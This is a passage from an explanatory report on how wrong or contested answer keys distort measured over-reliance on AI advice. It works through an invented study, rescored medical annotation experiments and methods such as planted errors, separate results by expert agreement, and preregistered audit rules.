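The stronger AI was right and the key wrong on 95 questions, and participants first gave the key's wrong answer on a fifth of these, or 19. Another 18 cases do belong in the measure of relative self-reliance, because the participant's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. In about one more, the participant, the key and the AI were all wrong. So in 19 of the 38 cases used for the measure, the participant was wrong and should have switched to the AI's answer.

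The 95 questions break down as follows:

| First answer | What the participant does | Decisions | Counts as accepting a wrong AI answer | Counts in relative self-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right, same as the AI's | keeps it | 38 | yes | no |
| wrong, same as the key | switches to the AI | 16 | yes | as a failure |
| wrong, same as the key | keeps it | 3 | no | as a success |
| wrong, differs from the key | switches to the AI | 32 | yes | no |
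| wrong, differs from the key | keeps it | 6 | no | no |

In 38 of these cases, the participant found the right answer alone, saw that the AI gave the same answer, and kept it. The team would record each as over-reliance. The newer measures have the advantage of dropping these cases, because the participant's first answer matches the AI's.

These measures are still badly wrong on the cases they include. With the stronger AI, measured relative self-reliance is 46%, while the true figure is 75%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses a narrower definition of over-reliance, which counts only switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. By that definition, the true rate is 25% and the measured rate is 54%. The team would record about 20 such switches, but in 16 of them the participant would have moved from a wrong answer to a right one.

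This gets worse when laypeople share the misconception of the expert who wrote the key. If every wrong first answer on these questions matched the wrong key, 57 of the 77 recorded cases would be spurious, and relative self-reliance would be about 32%.

| Measure | True value | Measured with the weaker AI | Measured with the stronger AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 50% | 73% |
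| Under-reliance | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Gap between accepting correct and wrong answers | 50 points | 39 points | 17 points |
| Relative AI reliance | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 69% | 46% |

Five of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used another measure, final accuracy among people who first disagreed with the AI. In the invented study with the stronger AI, wrong keys would lower it from 80% to 73%. Wrong keys don't affect two other common measures, because neither uses the key. The agreement fraction is how often people's answers match the AI's, and the switch fraction is how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's. Without the key, however, researchers can't use either measure to distinguish sensible decisions from foolish ones.

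### One experiment scored against two sets of labels

The figures so far are calculated, but Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored one set of real human decisions against two expert standards in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with an AI, 28 days apart. In the AI session, they gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

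The first standard was the labels in the public collection that the X-rays came from. The AI had learned from other labelled images in the same collection. The team chose the 50 images so that the AI would disagree with these labels on 15 of them. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists set the second standard. They graded the images without seeing the original labels or the AI's answers, then met to settle their differences.

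The new panel placed 23 of the 50 images in a grade between healthy and arthritic, where neither answer is clearly right. It agreed with the old labels on 22 of the other 27 images and changed the remaining five from healthy to arthritic.

Baltay and colleagues report over-reliance as a share of all decisions made with the AI. Dividing by the share of images on which the AI counted as wrong gives the more usual measure:

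| Images | Labels | AI answers counted as wrong | Over-reliance as a share of all decisions | Share of "wrong" AI answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all 50 | original | 15 | 15.6% | 52% |
| the 27 clear ones | original | 7 | 11.4% | 44% |
| the 27 clear ones | new | 6 | 7.8% | 35% |

The drop from 15.6% to 11.4% comes from leaving out the 23 doubtful images. The further drop to 7.8% comes from changed labels on just five images.

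On three of the five relabelled images, the AI had said there was arthritis, and students agreed with it 101 times out of 153. All of these agreements counted as over-reliance under the old labels but as appropriate reliance under the new ones. On the other two images, the AI had said the knee was healthy, and the new labels changed 51 agreements from appropriate reliance to over-reliance, so the old labels had caused scoring errors in both directions.

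If the panel was right, three of the seven apparent AI errors (43%) on the clear images were correct answers. The formula for independent errors predicts 44% when there is only one wrong option (q = 1). The match is this close partly by luck, because there are so few images.

The published counts imply that under-reliance on these 27 images was about the same under either set of labels, as expected from the arithmetic, with students rejecting about 15% of the AI's correct answers in both cases.

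Students changed their diagnosis 101 times on the clear images after seeing the AI's answer (coincidentally the same number as above). Under the old labels, 68 of these changes were improvements and 33 were mistakes, compared with 61 and 40 under the new labels. Correcting the labels therefore lowered the broad measure of over-reliance but raised the number of harmful changes. Correcting a small answer key can move two measures in opposite directions, depending on which labels change and what people answered first.

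The choice of labels even affected which students seemed to do well. Under the old labels, more extraverted students were less accurate, and this held after the team corrected for testing several traits. Under the new labels, the association disappeared and its sign reversed. Baltay and colleagues draw no conclusion about personality, which is sensible given that they tested six traits on 51 people. But a team with only the old labels might well have published a finding that extraverts are less accurate.

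The new labels may not be better than the old ones. When the three readers worked separately on the five-grade scale, their agreement was only slightly above chance (a kappa of 0.181, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also gave higher grades on average than the original labels, so they may have been more inclined to see arthritis. Baltay and colleagues claim only that the conclusions about behaviour changed between the two expert standards.

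The amount of over-reliance also depended heavily on how the team labelled the 23 doubtful images. When it counted them all as healthy, 354 of the 2,550 decisions were cases of over-reliance. When it counted them all as arthritic, 533 of the same decisions were. Ibrahim and colleagues give medicine as an example of a field where researchers can check over-reliance against verifiable outcomes, but this experiment shows that a medical label can be as debatable as many others.

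### Teaching participants to distrust correct advice

If participants never see the answer key, researchers can correct it afterwards and rescore everyone. Rescoring isn't enough if participants got feedback based on the key during the study, because someone who was wrongly told that the AI had made a mistake may treat its next answer differently. Researchers can't tell from a corrected key what that person would have done otherwise.

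In a version of the invented study, each participant answers 20 questions with the stronger AI and sees the keyed answer after each one. The AI makes one real mistake in 20 questions on average, but the feedback marks nearly three of its answers wrong, about two of which are actually right. A participant who pays attention to the feedback will conclude that the AI is wrong about 14% of the time.

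False reports of AI errors may be harmful. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, cite research in which people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. In their own experiment with 249 people, some took a tutorial on logic questions. Anyone who chose a wrong option saw the correct answer, with explanations of why it was right and why their own choice was wrong. The team added the explanations because people may not believe a bare answer that contradicts theirs.

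The effect depended on how people had rated themselves. Those who had overestimated their performance went on to rely on the AI more appropriately, while those who had underestimated it relied on the AI significantly less appropriately and performed worse. He et al. suspect that learning how well they had done gave the second group the illusion that they were better than the AI.

Nothing suggests that the tutorial's answers were wrong. But if the tutorial were built on a wrong key, participants would be more likely to believe its answer than a wrong answer given without an explanation. They might then apply the same bad reasoning to later questions whose keys are right.

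The usual measures can make this damage look like an improvement. Suppose false feedback makes participants more suspicious of answers that sound too clever, so that they accept 80% of the stronger AI's correct answers instead of 90%, while still accepting 40% of its wrong ones. Measured over-reliance falls from 73% to 67%, although true over-reliance hasn't changed. Measured under-reliance rises from 10% to 20%, and that change is real. The team would report that feedback reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, although its only effect was to make people reject more correct answers.

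Bo and colleagues found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 400 people. Warnings and other interventions reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, because people also followed less of the good advice. A wrong answer key is unlikely to explain this result, because the researchers used two logic questions from the American law school admission test, with the test's official answers, and two jars of beans they had counted by hand.

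Their participants could also earn bonuses worth up to 20% of their pay, with one chance to earn them before seeing the AI's advice and another afterward. Bonuses like these depend on the key too. In the invented study with the stronger AI, participants' final answers would be right on 870 questions. A team that paid for matches with the key would pay nothing for 87 of those right answers and would pay for about four wrong ones.

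If the team pays bonuses in one sum at the end, errors in the answer key are unfair to participants but don't change their answers. A bonus shown after each question works as feedback and gives participants a reason to answer as they think the question's writer would, which is a different task from judging the AI.

AI developers face a related problem. Ansari and colleagues warn that training a model to score higher on flawed questions can reinforce incorrect behaviour and penalise correct reasoning.

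### Why the AI may not deserve the benefit of the doubt

The calculations assume that the AI's errors are independent of the key's, but the two can share mistakes.

The AI in the earlier audit example is wrong on 50 questions and gives the key's wrong answer on 30 of them. The team marks 90 of its answers wrong, but 70 of those are correct. Measured over-reliance is 79%, even higher than with independent errors, because the team marks most of the AI's real mistakes correct and so leaves them out of the measure.

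The study also misses real over-reliance on the 30 mistakes that the AI shares with the experts. Participants accept 12 of them, which the team records as good judgement, and reject 18, which it records as under-reliance. A study can therefore exaggerate over-reliance on questions the AI got right and miss it on questions where the AI and the experts are wrong in the same way.

In the knee study, the AI was trained on labels from the same collection, so it seemed likely to repeat their mistakes. Baltay and colleagues found no sign of this in their 50 images. The AI agreed with the old label on 61% of the images where the panel disagreed with that label, and on 82% of the rest. They note that they chose the images to balance the AI's errors, so the result is little evidence of how the AI behaves in general.

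A persuasive AI may also mislead the auditors. Suppose they review all 143 questions on which the stronger AI and the key disagree. They correctly side with the AI on 95, but they also accept ten of its 48 wrong answers. Participants probably found the same answers convincing, so the audit would remove the clearest cases of over-reliance. If participants had accepted 19 of the 48 wrong answers, including eight of those ten, over-reliance would really be 40%. Measured over-reliance after the audit would be only 29%, because participants accepted 11 of the 38 wrong answers that remain.

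A wrong AI answer can contain a lot of sound work. One physics problem that Ansari and colleagues describe required adding up three numbers that come from the symmetries of certain diagrams. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found all three (48, 16 and 128) but added up their reciprocals instead. An auditor who checked the physics line by line could easily approve the answer without noticing that the model had answered a different question.

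The model made the same mistake in all four attempts, so asking it again would only have made the wrong answer look more reliable. Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from several AIs. Overall, they gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but the rate rose to more than 10% when the AIs agreed on the wrong answer. Auditors have more expertise and time than these teams did, but agreement between AIs may still sway them.

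Agreement between AIs is weaker evidence that an answer is right when they often make the same mistakes. Suppose a second AI is also wrong on 5% of the questions, and the team asks it about the 143 disagreements. When it gives the same answer as the first AI, that answer is 99% likely to be right if their errors are independent. The probability is 79% if the second AI repeats half of the first one's mistakes, and 66% if it repeats all of them, which is the same as before the team asked it.

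## Scoring questions on which experts legitimately differ

All the arithmetic so far assumes that each question has one right answer, even if the key lists a different one. The housing-law question from the first section may not have one. Suppose five experienced housing lawyers read the whole file to find the tenant's best argument against eviction. Three choose B and two choose C. They read each other's reasons, and nobody changes their mind. The AI recommends C, and a participant who had first chosen B switches to C.

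If the answer key lists B, a participant who switches to C on the AI's advice has over-relied. But if a colleague who preferred C had replaced one of the three lawyers who wrote the key, the same switch would count as good judgement.

### Telling a contested question from a wrong key

A three-to-two split doesn't show that a question is contested. Suppose 80% of qualified experts would choose B and the rest C. About a quarter of five-expert panels would still split three to two, and in about one in twenty of all panels, three experts would choose C and two B.

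Larger panels give a more reliable estimate of how experts divide on a question. If 80% of a profession favors one answer, a panel of 25 experts would typically split about 20 to 5, and fewer than 2 panels in 100 would split as evenly as 15 to 10. But few teams can find 25 experts for one question, and even a stable split doesn't explain why experts differ, since the other 20% may have learned the same mistake.

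Adjudication brings out the reasons for disagreement and usually catches simple mistakes. But people also give in because a colleague is senior or because it's late, so it is safer to have everyone record a final answer privately after the discussion. Adding another person to break a tie doesn't settle much. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, treat an adjudicator's label as one more expert's opinion, because a different adjudicator might have chosen the other side.

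More information can resolve a disagreement between experts when discussion can't. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five image-recognition networks to diagnose skin lesions and found 823 images that every network got wrong. They showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, 190 of these images and 80 that every network had got right. The dermatologists agreed with each other less on the difficult images (kappa 0.275) than on the easier ones (kappa 0.456). Their diagnoses matched the labels only 29.6% of the time on the difficult images, compared with 66.2% on the easier ones.

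Most of the lesions in the difficult images evidently had a right answer that was correctly labelled but not visible in the photograph. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of 254 labels among these images, and microscopic examination of the tissue had confirmed 245 of them. The dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because the photographs were poor. They also worked alone, so nobody knows how many of their disagreements they would have resolved by discussing them.

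Whether a question is contested therefore depends on what evidence the experts have. A team that has the tissue results can use them as its answer key and measure whether participants reached the truth. But it would be unfair to attribute a participant's wrong answer to poor judgement when six specialists did little better from the same photograph.

Experts also disagree about tissue results. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals in which specialists reading the tissue agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5.

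### Noise, information or missing know-how

How a team should handle lasting disagreement among experts depends partly on what it thinks disagreement is. The oldest view treats it as noise around a single truth. On this view, a patient has cancer or doesn't, whatever the doctors think, and combining several opinions brings the answer closer to the truth. If five experts are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. The idea of over-reliance also still makes sense on this view, because an AI answer can be wrong only if there is a correct answer.

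The argument is weakest for close votes. When the same five experts split three to two, their majority is right only 70% of the time, because two votes on each side cancel out and leave one. A team learns no more about the answer from such a split than from a single expert, though it does learn that the question is difficult.

Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, argues that much disagreement is information worth keeping. In one of her examples, a person asked whether everything is OK replies that they're just mad at their agent. Careful readers can take that as a yes or a no, and a key that records only the majority's reading doesn't show that both were reasonable. She prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Earlier research she cites found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

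Plank acknowledges that some odd labels are slips of attention rather than valid perspectives. She describes separating errors from plausible variation as an open problem, so anyone who keeps all the votes will also keep some mistakes. Her examples also come largely from language and images, and variation is much harder to defend in the last line of a physics calculation.

The third position is that a written answer, or even a full set of them, leaves out the most important part of expertise. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) distinguishes "know-what", the conclusion an expert writes down, from "know-how", the practices by which experts reach a judgement they can act on. In a real case, the housing lawyers would probably plead both arguments and ask the tenant for any missing letters. They split three to two because a multiple-choice question made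 them choose one argument, and counting their votes more carefully wouldn't show how they would have handled the case.

These views mostly suit different kinds of question. The first suits an arithmetic slip, the second the tone of a reply, and the third often a diagnosis or a legal strategy. But the third is the least useful for scoring, because someone who accepts it knows why the key is inadequate but has no other key to use.

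### Five AI tools at one hospital

The evidence for the know-how position comes from Lebovitz and colleagues, who spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital in 2019. They followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, who were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. One tool estimated a child's skeletal age from an X-ray of the hand, one outlined brain tumours, two assessed possible breast cancers, and one sorted chest X-rays by urgency.

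The tools' reported accuracy looked excellent. Managers relied on a standard accuracy measure on which 1.0 is perfect, and the developers of the bone-age tool reported 0.989. The managers asked where the developers' answer keys came from, but at first they just checked the credentials of the people who wrote them.

The hospital then tested the five tools on its own cases, using answer keys its experts wrote, and all five disappointed. The brain-tumour tool's output included half the patient's scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

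Managers looked for an explanation in how experts had produced the labels. The people who labelled mammograms for the breast tool hadn't looked at the patient's earlier images, because the developers wanted a like-for-like comparison with the AI. Skipping those images in the clinic would be malpractice. The managers also began to doubt their own standard. One of them said of bone-age readings, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." They debated one label at length, concluded that several diagnoses were equally likely, and decided that recording any of them as the truth was unacceptable.

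Biopsies and long-term follow-up provided stronger evidence for the two breast tools, but this evidence was expensive and often unavailable, so the hospital's own tests relied on one radiologist's opinion in most cases. Managers couldn't tell whether the tools brought any benefit, and their future was unclear when the study ended.

The other three went forward despite their results. For bone age and brain tumours, the managers found a flawed tool more attractive because they had discovered how unreliable their own methods were. They accepted the chest tool because it only changed the order of the queue, and a radiologist would still read every X-ray.

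The study covers one hospital and tools that are now old. Its evidence against the tools is also somewhat circular, because the managers judged them disappointing by comparing them with the kind of labels they came to distrust. Anyone can see without an answer key that a scalp isn't a tumour, but it is hard to say how much of the bone-age tool's failure was due to the AI. The fieldwork is most convincing about the labels, which qualified people wrote under conditions in which they would not have been willing to treat a patient.

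### Experts as coin tosses

Elangovan and colleagues offer a simple way to calculate how expert disagreement affects scores. If 60% of experts back the majority answer to a question, another expert drawn from the same group has a 60% chance of giving it. An expert's expected score on a set of such questions is therefore 60%, however good the expert is.

If 60% of experts back the majority answer to each of 100 questions, the chance that an expert scores 80 or more is about 16 in a million. If 90% do, the chance is 99%. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions expects to score 50%, so the expert's expected lead over the guesser falls from 40 points at 90% agreement to 10 points at 60%. Guessing among four options lowers the expected score to 25%, but a participant who can rule out two of them and guesses between the rest still expects 50%.

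They tested the idea on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently set the key for 500 images, and three others had answered the same questions. Across nine conditions, the three averaged an accuracy of about 0.95 where the first five all agreed and 0.63 where the first five split three to two. The model predicts close to 1 in the first case and 0.60 in the second.

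The AI models scored differently. For the question of whether an image shows a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, the results were:

| How the five key-setters voted | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 Preview | GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |

The radiologists' lead over AI is 26 points where the key is most certain and 5 to 7 where it is least certain. The lead narrows mostly because the radiologists' scores fall by 31 points. A study with mainly uncertain cases could report that AI nearly matches radiologists at this task, even though the clear cases show that it doesn't.

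On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, four language models scored between 69% and 89% on questions where all five labellers agreed, and between 50% and 61% on questions where the labellers split three to two.

Another of the paper's examples, enlarged heart, needs more caution. Gemini's F1 score was only 0.02 below the radiologists' over all 500 images, but 0.35 below on the 162 where the key-setters were unanimous. Only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so a few mistakes could produce the whole difference. The gap in accuracy across all 162 was 7 points.

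Elangovan and colleagues also overgeneralize when they say that both humans and machines have an expected accuracy of 60% on questions that split experts three to two. That is true of a respondent who votes like another member of the panel, but a system that consistently gives the likelier answer can do better, as in the simulations by Richie and colleagues.

The coin-toss result also doesn't show whether experts disagree because some of them are wrong. Radiologists would score about 60% on close calls whether two of the five experts who set the answer key had made a mistake or both readings were reasonable.

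### One question scored five ways

Each scoring method gives a different result for the participant who followed the AI from B to C. To see the effect on a whole study, suppose the team in the invented study has corrected all 100 wrong keys, and that 100 of its 1,000 questions are like the lawyers' question, with experts permanently split three to two.

The stronger AI is wrong on 45 of the 900 settled questions. As before, participants accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones on these questions. On the 100 contested questions, it answers as another expert might, giving the majority answer 60 times and the minority answer 40 times. Participants find either answer persuasive and accept 70% of the AI's answers to these questions.

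| Scoring method | AI answers counted as wrong | Accepted | Over-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority key | 85 | 46 | 54% |
| Credit by share of experts | 93 | 51.6 | 55% |
| Separate results: settled questions | 45 | 18 | 40% |
| Separate results: contested questions, majority key | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Exclusion of contested questions | 45 | 18 | 40% |

A majority key counts the participant's switch as a full case of over-reliance. Contested questions make up a tenth of the study but account for nearly half of the AI's apparent errors, and they raise measured over-reliance from 40% to 54%. The published score doesn't show that a single expert's vote decided each of the 40 errors on contested questions. Measured over-reliance in the knee X-ray experiment was similarly sensitive to how the team labelled the doubtful images.

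**Credit by share** treats the AI's answer, C, as 60% wrong and 40% right, so accepting it adds 0.6 of a case of over-reliance. If the AI had recommended B, accepting it would have added 0.4. This is the same as using each of the five experts as the key in turn and averaging the counts.

This method gives an over-reliance of 55%, slightly above the figure for the majority key, though it may seem fairer. Every contested question now adds something to the AI's errors, even when the AI gave the majority answer. A participant who made no mistakes on the settled questions, and accepted the AI's answer on contested ones only when most experts agreed with it, would still have an over-reliance of 26%. Rejecting all the AI's answers on contested questions would bring that down to zero but increase under-reliance.

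There is evidence for using this method to compare AI systems. Lionetti and colleagues point out that a majority key treats an image that six of ten experts call positive the same as one that all ten call positive. When they re-scored image-recognition networks using the share of annotators as the label, the ranking often changed, sometimes including first place. The new rankings were also steadier when they resampled the annotations. However, steadier rankings aren't necessarily more correct, and students supplied the labels for one of the skin datasets. For studies of reliance, the main objection is that a share of votes isn't a probability of being right. An answer gets as much credit from two experts who made the same mistake as from two who had a good argument.

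Reporting **separate results by level of agreement** puts the participant's switch in its own group. Over-reliance is then 40% on settled questions. On contested questions, acceptance is 70% whether the AI took the minority or the majority side, so participants weren't telling the two apart. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results this way whenever even experts score low, along with the number of questions and expert answers behind each group. The groups can be small, which makes the estimates imprecise. With 28 acceptances in 40 decisions, the 95% interval runs from 55% to 82%. Grouping by agreement also can't separate contested questions from merely difficult ones, and questions on which all five experts share a misconception will be in the unanimous group.

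**Comparison with a held-out expert** measures how well an expert would do under the same scoring. Each of the five lawyers is scored by the share of the other four who agree. The three who chose B each agree with two of the other four and score 50%, while the two who chose C each agree with one and score 25%, so the lawyers average 40%. The participant who ended on C also averages 40% against the same groups of four, and so by this standard did as well as the average lawyer. A participant who stayed with B would average 60%.

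The comparison with experts provides a baseline for over-reliance. When the AI gives the minority answer, two of the five experts chose the same answer without seeing the AI's, so the 70% acceptance rate on those questions should be compared with 40% rather than zero. The baseline does not show how experts would react to the AI's advice, which they might have found just as persuasive.

Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, scored three AI models against dermatologists' diagnoses. Three dermatologists had each listed up to three diagnoses for photographs that patients took themselves. The strictest measure was whether a first choice matched the combined first choice of two dermatologists. The best model matched it 29.1% of the time, about as often as the held-out dermatologist (28.6%). On the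 loosest measure, which counted any overlap with either of those two dermatologists' lists, the held-out dermatologist scored 74.4% and the model 68.4%.

Whether the AI equals a dermatologist depends on how much agreement the measure requires. The sample was also small and harder than average. The public data had merged the three dermatologists' lists, so Dolphin and Knowles could work out who had written what for only 78 of 318 suitable cases. Releasing every annotator's labels, as Plank urges, would have avoided this problem.

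**Exclusion** removes the participant's switch from the results and brings over-reliance back to 40%, which accurately describes behaviour on the remaining 900 questions. It doesn't measure what people do when the AI takes a side on a question that experts dispute. Dropping every question on which experts split can also remove real AI errors that someone needs to catch, possibly including those on the skin lesions that all five networks got wrong.

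Reporting separate results seems the best default because readers can use them to work out what the majority key or exclusion would have given, which they couldn't do in reverse from a single score. The held-out comparison is worth adding wherever a team has kept each expert's answers.

### What appropriate reliance can mean without a settled answer

A contested question may still have wrong answers. The lawyers disagree about B and C, but none of them would choose A or D. If the AI recommends D and a participant accepts it, that is over-reliance whichever lawyers are right. A team can therefore count acceptances of answers that no expert defends after discussion as over-reliance, and leave out the choice between B and C.

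A study can measure the AI's influence on that choice without an answer key. Suppose participants working without advice split evenly between B and C. If the AI recommends C to half of them and B to the rest, and 70% choose the answer it recommended, then recommending C rather than B has raised the share choosing C by 40 percentage points. This means that the AI, rather than the file, determined the answer for many of them. It doesn't mean that they were influenced too much, because it is sensible to give some weight to a competent adviser on a close question.

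A majority key can also distort measures of confidence. If 60% of experts choose B, a participant who picks B with 60% confidence matches expert opinion well. A majority key would mark that person right on every such question, making them appear underconfident by 40 points. The AI's stated confidence can go wrong in the opposite direction. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of cases. A standard adjustment, tuned to majority labels, cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 3.3 to 1.1 percentage points when measured against those labels. Against labels drawn from individual annotators, the gap grew from 6.3 to 9.6 points.

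An AI adjusted in this way could tell participants it is nearly certain about a question on which experts disagree. If they then accept its answer, the confidence it displayed is partly responsible. Tao and colleagues expect the problem to worsen as disagreement grows, but their dermatology tests used simulated annotators, so the size of the effect among real doctors is unknown.

The know-how position suggests judging how people reached a decision. Lebovitz and colleagues note that radiologists sued over a diagnostic error defend themselves by showing that they followed the profession's practices, since nobody expects them to always be right. A study could similarly record whether participants read the evidence against the AI's answer, or asked for a missing document when the screen allowed it. However, experts may also differ about what a careful person would have checked.

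How often people should accept a tool's answers also depends on what happens afterwards. The hospital's managers could tolerate a chest tool that wrongly marked some X-rays as urgent, because a radiologist would read them all anyway. Accepting the same tool's answers as often would be reckless if nobody looked at the X-rays afterwards.

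## Designing the study and correcting its results

Avoiding a bad answer key is easier than correcting for one afterwards. Before collecting data, a team can choose questions it can answer with near certainty, choose where the AI will be wrong, and set the rules for auditing the key. Each of these steps has drawbacks, and some suit only part of a study.

### Questions the researchers can settle

The safest questions have answers that researchers can derive or look up and participants can't. Bo and colleagues could count the beans in their jars. A team could also write a program that generates logic puzzles with their solutions, or ask participants what a patient's biopsy later showed. But using only such questions makes a study narrower. Nobody can derive a tenant's best argument against eviction, and many of the questions on which people will need to oversee AI are more like that one.

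Derived answers can also be wrong. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) give an illustrative example in which someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A reasonable database query counts the rows whose location column names the state, and returns 2. The true answer is 213, but the query misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. Venkat and Anjali also tested a system on BIRD, a public set of 1,534 questions whose reference answers come from database queries. The AI model that graded the answers judged 161 of the reference answers (10.5%) wrong. That is about the same rate as in the invented study, though experts have not confirmed the model's judgements. Having two people derive each answer separately should catch many such mistakes.

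### Planting the AI's errors

Over-reliance depends only on the questions the AI gets wrong, so a team can solve much of the problem by confirming the key on a limited number of questions and writing a wrong AI answer for each. If it measures over-reliance only on those questions, mistakes elsewhere in the key can't affect the result.

Planting errors also lets the team choose how many there are. The stronger AI in the invented study makes only 50 real mistakes. If participants accept 40% of them, the 95% interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 28% to 54%, even with a perfect key. With 200 planted errors and the same acceptance rate, it would run from about 33% to 47%.

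NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians and six fictitious cases. Some physicians got error-free ChatGPT suggestions, and others got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% of the participants did. Someone who never opens the advice can't over-rely on it, so a team that makes advice optional needs to record who saw it. The registry entry for *Trust or Verify?*, also a trial with physicians, specifies errors in only some of the cases, so a doctor can't do well by rejecting all the advice.

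The main drawback of planting errors is that they may not resemble real ones. Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in correct answers and checked whether their system would withhold those answers based on its confidence score. It withheld between 70% and 100% of them, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI had produced itself. The gap is hard to interpret exactly because the system also withheld a third or more of the unaltered answers, but they conclude that tests with planted errors overstate how well real ones are detected. Although their detector was a program, people may well show the same pattern if the planted errors are the kind a careful reader looks for.

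Planted errors can also be too hard. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They asked the programmers to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries. The resulting bugs were harder for people to catch than naturally occurring ones, and more severe on average. The comparison makes natural bugs look easier to catch than they are, because a person had already caught each of them once. Still, it seems that the people who write the errors can raise or lower the over-reliance a study measures.

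Comparisons between groups may be less affected by this than absolute rates. *DataTrace* (2026) tested three AI models on finding the cause of faults in data systems, using 258 planted faults and ten real incidents. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, though three models would do so by chance one time in six. The best model found the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones, but the two sets had hardly any types of fault in common.

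Planting more errors can also reduce the reliance a study is trying to measure. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and was wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. A team that plants errors in 200 of 1,000 questions is measuring reliance on an AI that is wrong at least a fifth of the time. To collect 200 errors at a 5% error rate, the team would need 4,000 decisions.

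The order of correct and incorrect suggestions matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, included to make the system credible, then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was correct. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed also used a simulated AI.

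Researchers can make planted errors more lifelike. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had GPT-4o write plans containing a specified type of error, such as one that could come from misreading the task, and checked the results by hand. However, different tasks got different types of error, so it is hard to tell whether participants were responding to the task or the error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) handles this better by putting four types of error at three levels of severity into nearly every paper, spread over three copies. It also keeps a clean fourth copy to count false alarms.

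A team can also test how closely its synthetic errors resemble real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) collected 100 workings in which a model had made multiplication mistakes, and found that nearly all of those mistakes also occurred among its synthetic errors. But training on the synthetic errors still failed to get models to correct themselves, so a close match may not be enough.

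The most convincing check on planted errors is to include some real ones. The team runs an AI on questions with confirmed keys, keeps its wrong answers, and compares how often participants accept those with how often they accept the planted ones. If the rates are far apart, the rate for planted errors is weak evidence of how much people rely on that AI.

### Rules fixed before the results

A team that audits its answer key after seeing the results will be tempted to stop when the results look right. It might search for errors at length if measured over-reliance is 73%, but not at all if it is 40%. So the team should decide in advance which questions auditors will review, how many objections trigger a closer look, how to handle questions nobody can settle, and which version of the key gives the main result. Auditors shouldn't see participants' answers.

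Venkat and Anjali went further than most by freezing the scoring code, the thresholds and the rule for excluding questions before generating any answers for their second test. They also took a hash of the code (a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes). One of their predictions then failed, and they reported it. They had lost the program that ran the first test, so they rebuilt it and the grading prompts, and listed this as a deviation. They set 100 wrong answers as the minimum for useful intervals in their plan, but the test produced 73. They admit that the registration sat in a private repository without a public timestamp, a weakness other teams could easily avoid.

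Fixed rules will sometimes turn out to be bad. The team can then change them, provided it discloses the change and also reports the result under the old rules.

### Correcting measured accuracy

If a study is already finished, the team can run the accuracy formula backwards to recover true accuracy, a, from the measured score, the key error rate, e, and the matching rate, q:

a = (measured accuracy − eq) / (1 − e − eq)

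Scores range from eq (3.3% in the invented study) for someone who is always wrong to 1 − e (90%) for someone who is always right. The formula calculates how far along that range a score lies. For the participant who scored 72.7%, it gives 69.3/86.7, or 80%, which is the participant's true accuracy.

Rogan and Gladen published the same calculation in 1978 for diagnostic tests. They wanted to know how common a disease is, given how many people test positive on an imperfect test:

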